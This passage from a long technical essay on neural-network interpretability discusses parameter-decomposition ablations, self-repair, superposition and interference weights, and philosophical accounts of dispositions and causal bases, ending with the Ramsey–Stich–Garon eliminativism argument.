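| Another late MLP piece | 0.243 | Other delimiters |
| Both late MLP pieces | 0.046 | Other delimiters |
| Layer 1 attention outputs | 0.015 | Nothing with any confidence |
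| Layer 2 attention outputs | 0.02 | Other closing brackets |
| Layer 3 attention outputs, except one | 0.498 | |

The two late MLP pieces, one in layer 2 and one in layer 3, have the largest direct attributions to ">". Without them, the model still predicts a delimiter, so they seem to underlie the choice of an angled bracket rather than the tendency to close brackets. The layer 2 attention outputs seem to play a similar role, since removing them raises the probability of a round closing bracket from 0.079 to 0.279. The layer 1 result is harder to interpret. After that ablation, the most likely continuation is the end of the text, with a probability of only 0.056, so the model has lost much more than its ability to predict the bracket. A large drop in a response's probability shows that the response depends on the removed piece, but nearly every other response may depend on it too. This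 is probably true of the one layer 3 output kept in the last row of the table, which seems mainly to set the size of later activations.

The figures for the two MLP pieces also help test whether their effects are independent. The odds of ">" are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Removing one piece divides the odds by 6.4, and removing the other divides them by 3.8. If the effects were independent, these factors would multiply, and removing both pieces would divide the odds by about 24. The actual figure is 25. If each piece could stand in for the other, the figure would be much larger than 24. If one worked only through the other, removing both would do no more damage than removing the one nearer the output. However, the attributions suggest the layer 2 piece works partly through layer 3, so the close match may be partly luck.

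Pruning with plain importance masks leaves only 14 subcomponents. They include a path from "<" through the layer 0 MLP and layer 2 attention to the two late MLP subcomponents. The 14 predict ">" correctly when everything else is removed, but they fail completely under adversarial masks.

Plain masks can make an essential piece look unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the layer 1 attention outputs from the set of 158 and ran the rest with plain masks. The probability of ">" stayed at about 1. Under adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 they got by removing the same pieces from the full model.

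### Her crown and his crown

The other case concerns pronouns. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and after "The prince lost" it gives "his" 0.512. The table shows how these probabilities change when the researchers keep only a pruned set of components intact and mask the rest in different ways.

| Prediction and size of set | Plain importance masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
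| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "her", 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "her", 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "his", 160 pieces | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six pieces form two routes. One carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through layer 3 attention. The other responds to the verb and raises the probability of pronouns that could follow it. The last column shows that the six pieces give the right answer only under favourable masks, although the first two columns alone could suggest that only these pieces matter and that the rest of the model interferes. Pruning with random masks doesn't reveal the problem either, since a set of 14 pieces pruned that way also fell below 0.0005.

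Removing the piece that writes the female information at "lost" changes the full model's top prediction to "his". The six pieces that plain pruning keeps for "his" are also active in some female contexts, and they still predict "his" on the princess prompt. Both results fit Bushnaq and colleagues' suggestion that "his" is the model's default, which it uses unless something indicates a woman.

### Fourteen pieces or 158

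Which set is the causal basis of the response to "< u , v"? Prior and her co-authors require a basis to be both sufficient and operative. The 14 pieces are sufficient when the rest of the network is absent, but it is present in the actual model. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six pronoun pieces raise the right token but don't suppress other pathways that would predict something else. The same is probably true of the 14, in which case many of the other 144 entries keep the rest of the network from interfering.

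One could argue that the restraining pieces are only background conditions, since we don't normally count the absence of foam as part of what makes a glass fragile. The weaker definition of a basis supports this view. It asks only that a property help explain the response when it occurs, so we can call the two late MLP pieces part of the basis without listing everything that might have stopped them. But the layer 1 attention outputs also help produce the response in the full model, though a test with plain masks makes them look dispensable. The 14 pieces are therefore best regarded as a sketch of the main route, and the larger set is the better candidate for the whole basis.

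Even the larger set is probably incomplete. Under a weak adversary, the corresponding set for "her" loses about a quarter of the original probability. With plain masks, the 158 pieces give ">" a probability of about 1 instead of 0.547, so they must leave out some of what keeps that probability lower in the original model.

### Rewriting what one piece writes

If a piece of the weights underlies a behavior, changing the piece should change the behavior in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons such as ":)" and "=(". They found six subcomponents in one layer 2 MLP matrix that are active on the first character of an emoticon and mostly inactive elsewhere, even on the same characters in other contexts. They chose one of the six and kept its reading direction v, but replaced its writing direction u with one that favours the letter "o". The edited matrix is

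W′ = W − (u + α û_o) vᵀ,

where û_o is the direction for "o" and α sets the strength of the edit. The sign is negative because this piece's activation is negative when it responds to an emoticon. The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to an existing weight matrix, to produce the same change in the same layer. They compared the edited models on how likely each was to predict "o" and how much its other predictions changed. Adapters trained on only 10 examples did better than the hand edit when the researchers counted side effects within 20 tokens of the emoticon, where the adapters had been trained to avoid them, but not when they counted them across the rest of the dataset. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better in both cases.

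Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them. This was also the first interpretable editing technique they tried. They measured success only on tokens where the chosen subcomponent is active, so the comparison leaves out any emoticons it misses. They picked the adapters' training examples the same way.

Goodfire, where the method's main developers work, presents the edit in its *Paper Summary* as evidence that VPD finds real machinery in the model. The edit does show that v detects emoticons well. But someone could train a separate detector on the model's activations, get a similar direction, and add a matrix that writes "o" whenever the detector responds. This would also produce surprised faces, but it would not show that the added matrix had been part of the network. The edit also doesn't show that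 the old writing direction produced the original emoticons, because five other emoticon pieces remained in place. Removing the six pieces, one at a time and all together, would test that more directly.

### Backup causes and masked dispositions

Ablations are harder to interpret when the rest of the network changes in response, as often happens in language models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the score of the model's preferred token without passing through later layers. They also replaced each layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how much the score fell. The fall should be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers also lose whatever they would have used from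 that output. In most layers it was smaller. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later one contributed more than usual, seemingly compensating for the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for such backups.

This is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several families of models on ordinary training text, even when they ablated a single attention head, one of the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. They define it as

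self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

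Some self-repair comes from parts unrelated to the removed head's task. Before producing its scores, a language model divides its final activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this accounts for 30 percent of self-repair. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a similar step. Removing a piece of its weights outright resembles replacing a head's output with zeros, the kind of ablation that changed this size most in Rushing and Nanda's tests. The measured effect of an ablation can therefore be too small even if no other part takes over.

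In other cases, another part does take over. In the two-name sentences described earlier, certain heads copy the right name, and later heads copy it if researchers remove the first ones. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the earlier heads normally cancel the signal once they have acted. When the two researchers gave the later heads the input the earlier ones receive, the later heads began to copy names too. They consider this explanation speculative and note that induction heads do not seem to have such backups.

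Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these results with an old problem about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw caused the break, but Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without it. This is called preemption, and the backup heads are an example. If the rocks arrive together and either would have been enough, the break is overdetermined, as it was with the two halves of Schaffer's rock. Removing either cause alone makes no difference. Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and thinks that causes in these models usually add up, as the two bracket pieces seem to. He recommends testing combinations of parts and switching parts on where they are normally off.

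Adversarial masks test combinations of pieces, which helps with overdetermination, but preemption is harder for them to handle. Suppose piece A produces a response, and piece B would produce it only if A were gone. Pruning could keep B and discard A, because B guarantees the right output whatever the masks do to A. The pruned set would then be sufficient, but it would contain the backup instead of the piece that produces the response in the intact model. To tell A from B, researchers have to look at what each piece contributes when the model is intact.

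Removing a part can also have little effect because something else is already blocking it. Philosophers call a disposition masked when an outside factor stops it from showing but leaves its basis intact, as the foam does for the glass. The pronouns may be an example. If "his" is the model's default, the parts that favour it are still in place when the prompt mentions a princess, but the information that she is female blocks their usual effect. Removing one of these parts would then hardly change the prediction of "her", even though the part contributes to the model's underlying tendency to predict "his". That tendency appears when researchers remove the female information instead.

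Rushing and Nanda describe a similar pattern inside a single response. An early part adds x to a token's score, and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x. If we remove the early part, the later one no longer subtracts 0.7x, so the score falls by only 0.3x even though the early part contributed x. If the cancellation were complete, removing the early part would not change the score.

If removing a component changes nothing, the component may be unused, have a backup, be a backup itself, or have its effect masked. Researchers can use further ablations to tell these cases apart, but only if they have some idea of what else to remove.

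In the bracket case, the model predicts ">" after "v" and, with a probability of 0.119, after "u", but it doesn't predict a closing bracket after the comma, and it is unresolved why. Perhaps the pieces for ">" are active at the comma but the comma's own pieces outweigh them, which would make the disposition masked. Or perhaps the comma keeps them from becoming active, so the triggering conditions are not met. A good first step would be to measure the activity of the two late MLP pieces at the comma.

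### What the arrows leave out

An attribution graph shows which pieces influence which, but it isn't enough to compute the model's output. Each arrow is a single number, so it doesn't show how one piece's influence depends on the others. Suppose two pieces have activations a and b, both equal to 1, and feed one neuron. If the neuron computes ReLU(a + b), its output is 2. If it computes ReLU(a + b − 1), its output is 1. The derivative with respect to each input is 1 in both cases, so with full importance the arrows are identical. But if we remove b, the first neuron still outputs 1, while the second outputs 0 because it needs both inputs. The graph doesn't show this difference.

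Goodfire calls the graph "a rough approximation" of how strongly the subcomponents interact. Arrows that pass through attention can be much too small, because of the same problem with gradients that affected APD. The subcomponents' short labels, written by a language model, can also be incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues found some that missed part of what a subcomponent responds to.

Following the arrows from one piece to the next can also mislead. Mueller retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, the output may depend on piece B, and B on piece A, even though removing A leaves the output unchanged. A chain of strong arrows from A to the output is therefore a good reason to ablate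 A, but the ablation is still needed to show whether removing A changes the output.

However, discarding every piece that fails this test would lose part of the explanation. Mueller examined a circuit that helps a small language model continue numbered lists. The circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with no inputs, because the method had kept only parts that affected the final prediction. When he looked for what activated this feature, he found earlier features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Researchers could do the same for brackets by pruning for the activation of one of the late MLP pieces instead of for the token ">".

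A full account would give the function that connects each piece to those before it. This function is simplest for matrices that read directly from the model's running total of activations, since the connection is then almost linear. It is hardest to find for pieces that read from MLP neurons, because each neuron may combine many earlier pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues crudely estimated how often pieces drive the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs interacted weakly, but a few pieces interacted with nearly all the others, and the layer 1 MLP had especially many interactions. Researchers can find a causal basis without all these functions, but it is then hard to predict how the same pieces will respond to a new input.

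### From one prompt to others

A disposition covers many possible inputs, but each of these pruned sets comes from one prompt. The "her" and "his" prompts differ only in one noun and the pronoun that follows from it, yet their sets of 150 and 160 entries share only 95, which makes 215 distinct entries in total. With plain masks, the six pieces for "her" also work on "The lady lost", again giving "her" a probability of 0.895. With random masks, the probability is 0.969 on the original prompt but 0.275 on the new one. Testing with plain masks alone would have made the small set appear to work just as well on the new prompt.

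The choice of prompts also determines which disposition we study. The pieces found with "< u , v" seem to distinguish angled brackets from others, and a model could use different pieces to close a quotation. "Closing brackets" may then name several dispositions with overlapping bases. Christensen and Smith's edits affected the step from athlete to sport more than the reverse, so one description may not correspond to one set of weights. Mueller recommends using varied prompts to find causes and a separate set, different in controlled ways, to check them.

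Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine the sets from many prompts, first for a narrow behavior such as bracket closing and then for broader ones, but they are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough. One could test this by pruning on many bracket prompts and recording the number of distinct pieces in the combined set after each one. If the number levels off and the combined set survives adversarial masks on new prompts, the set is a plausible basis for the behavior as a whole. If the number keeps growing, each prompt's set accounts for little beyond the response to that prompt.

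## What superposition leaves shared between behaviors

Even if the combined set for bracket closing leveled off, many of its weights would probably also appear in the sets for other behaviors. The sets for "her" and "his" share more than half of their entries. Sets may overlap because two behaviors use the same machinery, because the decomposition put two separate circuits into one piece, or because superposition makes the weights for one behavior slightly disturb another. A better decomposition could separate merged circuits, but the overlap would remain where two behaviors use the same machinery.

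### Machinery that many behaviors use

In the 67-million-parameter language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found two attention subcomponents that are important on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens, compared with about 2 percent for the average live subcomponent. These two are likely to be among the important subcomponents for any behavior we study, so they fail the condition that a behavior's basis be idle on other inputs.

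Behaviors can share operations even without superposition. Some operations are useful in almost any text, such as bringing forward information from the preceding token or keeping the activations at a suitable size. A network with unlimited neurons might still perform each of them only once.

One could argue that a piece like this is a background condition and not part of the basis for closing brackets, because it is just as active when the model predicts a comma. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about dispositions. Gilbert Ryle argued that a lasting trait such as politeness can't cause someone to pass the salt at a particular moment. The cause has to be an event, such as hearing a neighbour ask for it. Following John Stuart Mill, Kistler replies in *The Material Mind* that stable factors contribute to an effect just as much as changes do. For example, a constant voltage and a wire's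 constant resistance together determine the current.

By Kistler's reasoning, a piece that is nearly always on can be one of the causes of every closing bracket, but it can't explain why the model predicts a bracket in one place and a comma in another. The explanation lies in the pieces that differ between the two cases. An engineer who wants to remove the behavior needs those pieces too, because ablating a piece that matters on 99.8 percent of tokens would damage almost everything the model does.

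### Separate circuits merged into one piece

Suppose that one circuit reads the direction v₁ and writes u, while another reads v₂ and also writes u. Their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ,

which is still a column times a row, so it still has rank one. A decomposition can therefore list the two circuits as a single subcomponent.

Neither the ablation tests nor the importance loss prevents the two circuits from being merged into one piece. When only the first circuit is in use, the activations contain nothing along v₂, so the merged piece writes exactly what the first circuit would have written alone. If the two circuits are never in use together, merging doesn't change the importance loss, because one piece is important each time either way. If they are sometimes in use together, merging lowers the loss, because one piece is then important instead of two.

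When many circuits share neurons, merging can leave each rank-one piece serving several circuits. Suppose 64 circuits, each three neurons wide, share layers of 21 neurons. No two circuits need to have more than one neuron in common, because 21 neurons form 210 pairs and each circuit uses three, which leaves room for as many as 70 circuits. Between one layer and the next, each circuit needs up to three rank-one pieces, one for each neuron it writes to, for a total of up to 192. But pieces that write to the same neuron have the same writing direction, so they can merge into one. That leaves 21 pieces, each serving about nine circuits.

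An input that uses one circuit needs three pieces with either list, so the importance loss is the same for both. But the shorter list is just the rows of the weight matrix, one for each neuron, and parameter decomposition was supposed to improve on that description.

VPD's frequency penalty is meant to prevent this. In simplified form, it is

frequency cost = Σ_c n_c log₂(1 + n_c),

where n_c is the number of times that subcomponent c is important. The logarithm makes each use of a piece more expensive the more often the piece is used. If two circuits are in use 100 times each and never together, two separate pieces cost 200 × log₂ 101, or about 1,332. A merged piece costs 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530, so it is cheaper to keep them apart. With 64 circuits in use 100 times each, one at a time, the 192 pieces cost about 128,000 and the 21 merged ones about 189,000.

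Merging the circuits lowers the penalty when they often coincide. If both are in use 100 times and always together, the penalty for the merged piece is only 666. Considering this penalty alone, merging gives the lower total once they coincide in about 22 of the 100 cases, and the importance loss reduces that threshold further. Circuits that tend to appear in the same texts may therefore still end up in one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues see signs that some merging remains. The incomplete labels mentioned earlier could be another sign, since a label that describes only one of two merged circuits would leave out half of what the piece responds to, but those labels could also just be badly written.

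The equation also doesn't determine whether the network has two circuits that write the same thing or one circuit that responds to two kinds of input, because the weights are identical in both cases. The frequency penalty produces two pieces whenever the inputs are separate enough, but this split is a sensible convention rather than a finding about the network.

Listing uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ separately helps us leave unneeded weights out of a behavior's causal basis. If they were merged and the merged piece were important for the behavior, we might include all of u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, even though uv₂ᵀ is inactive whenever the behavior occurs. Listing them separately also lets an engineer remove one circuit without removing the other.

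### A leak in the five-feature network

The five-feature network had no leaks, because its bias of −0.309 exactly cancelled the overlap between neighbouring arrows. Suppose we change all five biases to −0.2. With feature 1 at 1 and the others at 0, the network now gives

0.8, 0.109, 0, 0, 0.109.

The first output is closer to 1 than before, but the outputs for the two neighbours are no longer 0. If we ablate columns 2 and 5, the output becomes 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0.

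So the two columns were slightly involved in the response, even though they read features that were inactive. Removing them makes the network better at its task of reproducing its input. But a decomposition is supposed to reproduce what the network does, including its mistakes.

Columns 2 and 5 belong to the basis if we describe the manifestation as the exact list of five numbers. If we say only that the first output is 0.8, or that it is the largest, column 1 and the biases are enough.

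Training with SPD's importance loss resolves this in a similar way, automatically. With the settings used earlier for this network, marking column 2 as unimportant would add about 0.0018 to the average reconstruction error, while marking it as fully important would add 0.003 to the importance penalty. No intermediate importance gives a lower total loss than 0, so the loss is lowest when the leak is ignored. With a smaller importance penalty, the same column would count as important even though the network had not changed.

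One leak of this size does little harm, but an adversary can add up many of them. For example, suppose a later unit adds up the second outputs of 100 copies of the network, each with feature 1 on, and subtracts their fifth outputs. The leaks cancel, so the unit receives 0. It also receives 0 if we remove columns 2 and 5 from every copy. If we instead give all these columns random masks, the unit's input is typically about 0.45 away from 0. But if an adversary keeps column 2 and removes column 5 in every copy, the unit receives 10.9.

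The random error grows with the square root of the number of copies, whereas the adversary's error grows in proportion to the number of copies. Because of this kind of noise, Bushnaq and colleagues do not require complete robustness. The leaks are real effects of the weights. An explanation can omit any one of them, but their combined effect can be far too large to ignore.

### Interference in a small language model

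In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for unwanted effects like these in a model trained on text. The model, which they studied at the AI company Anthropic, is a single-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They describe it with virtual weights, each of which gives the direct effect of one unit on another, such as the effect of the current token on the score of a possible next token.

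The five-feature network has virtual weights too, namely the 25 entries of WᵀW. W has only ten entries, so training can't choose all 25 freely. The same constraint applies to the language model. It has 4,096 possible tokens, so a table of direct effects from each token to each possible next token has about 16.8 million entries. The model computes them from two tables that together contain about 2.1 million numbers.

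Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with the units of a transcoder, plus an error term to keep the output exact. They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, transcoder units and next-token scores, which gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. They define interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior, and they use two measurements to find them.

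The first measure, effectiveness, is how far a virtual weight changes the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a).

Here a lists how much the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and Var_p is the variance of these amounts, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. If the weight adds the same amount to every score, the variance is 0, because only differences between scores matter and the addition has no effect. The variance is also close to 0 if the weight only raises the score of a token that has almost no chance of coming next.

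A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when that weight is removed. It is negative if the model predicts text better without the weight.

In the main example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". However, the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions". Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" out of the top places and puts "E" second.

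A large connection may have almost no influence on what the model does. This supports using ablation to find the weights a behavior depends on, rather than looking for large ones. Large weights can still be helpful, though. For one transcoder unit that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights were on pieces of Chinese characters.

In another case, a unit active on line breaks in computer code received its largest direct inputs from the token's position in the text, which seemed unrelated to the unit's role. A second set of position inputs arrived through attention and almost exactly cancelled the first. The invented pair R and −R also cancelled, but here both influences are really in the network, so cancellation alone doesn't prove that the parts were invented.

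Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. But effectiveness varied continuously over ten orders of magnitude, and helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the range, so the weights did not fall into two groups, one for real circuits and one for interference.

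Removing interference still left many weights. In a random sample, 47.6 percent of the virtual weights were helpful on average, though not all of these results were statistically reliable. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 percent of the weights provide 90 percent of the total helpfulness, but that is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that tokens and transcoder units are the wrong parts to use, and that describing the same model with better parts might take far fewer connections.

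They expect similar interference between the parts that APD and VPD find, because those parts also pass information through activations with a limited number of dimensions. A decomposition that sums exactly to the weights can therefore still contain connections that serve no purpose.

A weight that makes the model worse at its training task can still be part of the causal basis of a behavior. If the model has a slight tendency to predict "utions" after "IN", the harmful weight is part of the basis of that tendency. Discarding weights just because they hurt training performance is especially risky when investigating an undesirable behavior, since those weights may help cause it.

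### Weights with one short description

A network could also be trained to have less overlap between behaviors. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights had to be exactly 0, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. The circuits were smaller than those in dense models, and different tasks had separate circuits. Some neurons matched simple concepts, such as how deeply one list is nested inside another.

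To test a circuit, the researchers fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation, and the model still performed the task. Deleting the few neurons in the circuit severely damaged performance. These results are evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the task and that the model uses it. But fixing everything outside the circuit at once is an easier test to pass than ablating the rest in any combination. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) presents evidence that the pruning can find circuits the original model doesn't really use. One reason to suspect this is that similar methods had found subnetworks that did well on image tasks in models with random weights.

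In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether one short description can capture when a single weight matters, across all the text a model normally handles rather than in a chosen task. They set the weight to 0, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to another language model. This second model proposed up to 100 short programs, each of which picks out certain positions in a text, such as every occurrence of "import" or "from".

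They scored each program by removing the weight everywhere and then restoring it only at the positions the program picks out. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that returns. They also restored the weight only at all the other positions and called the share that returned the inverse. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

A weight passes if its best program scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of all positions. The limit on positions excludes descriptions such as "always", so a weight that mattered equally on 99.8 percent of tokens could not pass.

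The table gives the share of nonzero weights in the MLPs that passed. The last column counts only weights whose descriptions worked reliably across ten more text samples.

| Model | On the text used to write the description | On new text | Reliably on new text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
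| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract reports that 12 to 31 percent of weights have a single short description, which is higher than the strictest figures for the sparse models. On all of these measures, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models lack such a description. But the gap between sparse and dense models is large, and it grows as the test becomes stricter.

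Part of the gap may arise because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights. Removing one weight therefore changes very little, and small changes are hard to describe reliably. The sample from Pythia-70m contained no weight with a large effect. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ordering of models when they compared weights with effects of similar size, but the dense models had few weights with large effects to compare. The method also misses some real patterns because the programs mostly check a token and its immediate neighbours, and can't easily express a condition such as "inside an open quotation".

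A weight with a single description may still serve several behaviors. In the Python model, one neuron responds mainly to numbers, and each of its nine nonzero input weights received its own description, with separate ones for numbers of one, two and three digits. Those descriptions are more specific than "detects numbers", but a model may do many different things with a two-digit number. The researchers point out that the descriptions identify when a weight matters, not what it computes.

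We would expect the low figures for dense models if single weights were the wrong parts to look at. The figures are a good reason to try decomposing the weights another way, but we can't tell from them whether VPD finds the right parts.

### One basis for several dispositions

One feature of an object can help explain several dispositions. The philosophical literature described earlier mostly concerns the reverse, where one disposition, such as fragility, has several possible bases in different materials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses free electrons, which are not tied to any one atom, as an example of the property that makes a live wire conduct electricity. The same electrons also carry most of the heat through a metal and make it shine by reflecting light.

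This might seem to count against Armstrong's view that a disposition is identical to its basis. If free electrons are the basis of both kinds of conduction, then conducting electricity and conducting heat would be the same disposition. Yet diamond conducts heat extremely well and electricity hardly at all. Armstrong could reply that the two bases are only partly the same, because vibrations of the atoms also carry some of the heat in a metal and nearly all of it in diamond.

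The reply is a useful model for networks, whichever view of dispositions is right. Neither definition of a causal basis given earlier requires the basis to underlie only one behavior, so a weight can meet either definition for closing brackets and also for matching quotation marks.

The claim that each behavior has its own basis could mean that no weight belongs to the bases of two behaviors. This is very unlikely in a language model, because some pieces are important on nearly every token. The claim could also mean only that each behavior's basis differs from the others, even if they share weights.

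The leaky five-feature network shows how the second claim can be true when the first is false. If we count the exact output as the manifestation, the basis of the response to feature 1 includes columns 5, 1 and 2, the basis for feature 2 includes columns 1, 2 and 3, and so on around the pentagon. Every column belongs to three bases, but no two bases are the same, so we can still say which columns underlie the response to feature 1 and why that response differs from the others.

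Shared weights make it harder to change one behavior alone. Removing column 1 abolishes the response to feature 1, but it also removes a leak of 0.109 from the responses to features 2 and 5. This side effect is small and is an improvement, but removing the free electrons from a metal to stop it conducting electricity would change its other properties much more. It is therefore worth measuring how much two bases overlap. Counting the pieces they share is a poor measure, because a column can make up nearly all of one basis and a tiny part of another.

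If two behaviors had exactly the same basis, only the input would determine which of them occurred. This would not always be a problem. The five-feature network uses column 1 whether feature 1 is at 1 or at 0.9, and nobody would insist that these are two dispositions. Kistler notes that calling someone intelligent seems to imply a series of conditionals, such as that she would easily solve a hard mathematical problem and would weigh her options well when facing a difficult choice. If a model used the same weights for two behaviors we had thought separate, we might similarly decide that they are two manifestations of one disposition. But we would not have to, since electrical conduction and shininess in metals are different dispositions even if free electrons explain both.

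### Which overlaps a better method could remove

Parameter decomposition can mistakenly merge parts that serve different behaviors into one subcomponent. Researchers can test whether a subcomponent is really the sum of uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ by ablating the two parts separately. Each ablation should disrupt one behavior and leave the other intact. A successful split would reduce the apparent overlap between the behaviors' weights without changing the network.

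The two attention pieces that are nearly always important need the same check. They might be general machinery, but a piece could also be important on 99.8 percent of tokens because it combines many circuits, each used on only a few. The frequency penalty strongly favors separating such circuits, so the fact that VPD left these pieces whole is some evidence that the sharing is real. The evidence would be stronger if researchers tried to split the two pieces and every split failed under adversarial ablation.

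Interference is at least partly a limit of the network itself. Among any five arrows of equal length in a plane, at least two are no more than 72° apart, so they overlap by at least 0.309. No way of listing the parts changes that. Changing the bias can reduce the leaks only by making the main output less accurate. Turner and colleagues point out that in the language model, you can't delete just one virtual weight by editing the original parameters, because each parameter contributes to many virtual weights.

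Designers can reduce the overlap by training the network differently, for example by forcing more of its weights to 0. Gao and colleagues found that this made their models easier to interpret but less capable. Training this way also produces a different network. A sparse model that closes brackets with a small, separate circuit shows that such a circuit can produce the behavior, but a dense model may close brackets in a different way.

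## The argument that networks hold no separable beliefs or desires

Philosophers were arguing about shared weights long before anyone tried to decompose them. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) claim that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then people have never had beliefs. Connectionism is the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks, and eliminativism about beliefs is the view that beliefs don't exist. The paper deals mainly with beliefs, but Ramsey and colleagues think the argument applies equally to desires.

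They defended only the conditional claim. They thought it was too early to tell whether human memory works this way, and they expected some readers to conclude that the networks are incorrect models of memory.

### Premises

The argument has four premises and one intermediate step:

1. Everyday psychology is a theory, which uses beliefs and desires to explain what people do.
2. According to this theory, beliefs and desires are separable states with meanings, and one of them can help to cause an action while another is idle.
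3. In certain networks, each item of information is spread over many weights, and each weight helps to store many items.
4. Therefore, no part of such a network stands for a single item and is active on some occasions but idle on others.
5. If the correct theory of the mind contains nothing that we could identify with beliefs and desires, they do not exist.

Ramsey and colleagues call the second premise propositional modularity and support it with examples. Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator, so people can apparently lose beliefs one at a time. Alice goes to her office, where she wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant. In everyday psychology, it is possible that she went only because she wanted to talk to the assistant, even if her wish to send e-mail would have been enough on its own.

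A butler says he stayed at the village hotel and returned by the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs, and infers that the butler is lying. We assume that there is a fact about which of these beliefs Clouseau used, and that he may have used only one.

The argument needs the last premise because a mistaken theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but the planets exist. But scientists stopped believing in caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat, because molecular motion was too unlike a fluid to be the same thing. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no precise rule distinguishes the two kinds of case.

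### Two small networks

To illustrate the third premise, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, which they call Network A, to classify 16 propositions as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". The network has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 68 weights and five biases. Eight input units encode the animal and the other eight encode what it has or lacks. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

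The network uses many weights to judge each proposition, and each weight contributes to many judgments. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that we can't sensibly ask whether its stored information about cats' paws helped it judge that dogs have fur.

They then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Older models of memory often gave each proposition its own node in a diagram, so adding this proposition to such a model would have meant adding one node. But Networks A and B differ in many places, and none of these differences can be singled out as the new proposition.

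Both networks also store the information that dogs have fur, yet Ramsey and colleagues find no common feature in their weights that corresponds to it. Everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group about which we can make general claims, but the networks that store this information would not form such a group when described by their weights.

Networks trained on identical data from different random starting weights usually end up with different weights, which weakens the comparison. Ramsey and colleagues do not report training a second network on the original 16 propositions, so we can't tell how many of the differences are due to the added proposition about fish eggs.

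In a sense, B even contains a removable part for the new proposition, which is the vector in parameter space we get by subtracting A's weights from B's. Ablating the whole vector turns B into A, which judges the original 16 propositions correctly but never learned the new one, and this resembles Henry's forgetting. However, removing half of the vector gives a network midway between A and B, which we have no reason to expect to work. Mechanistic faithfulness would therefore probably rule this part out.

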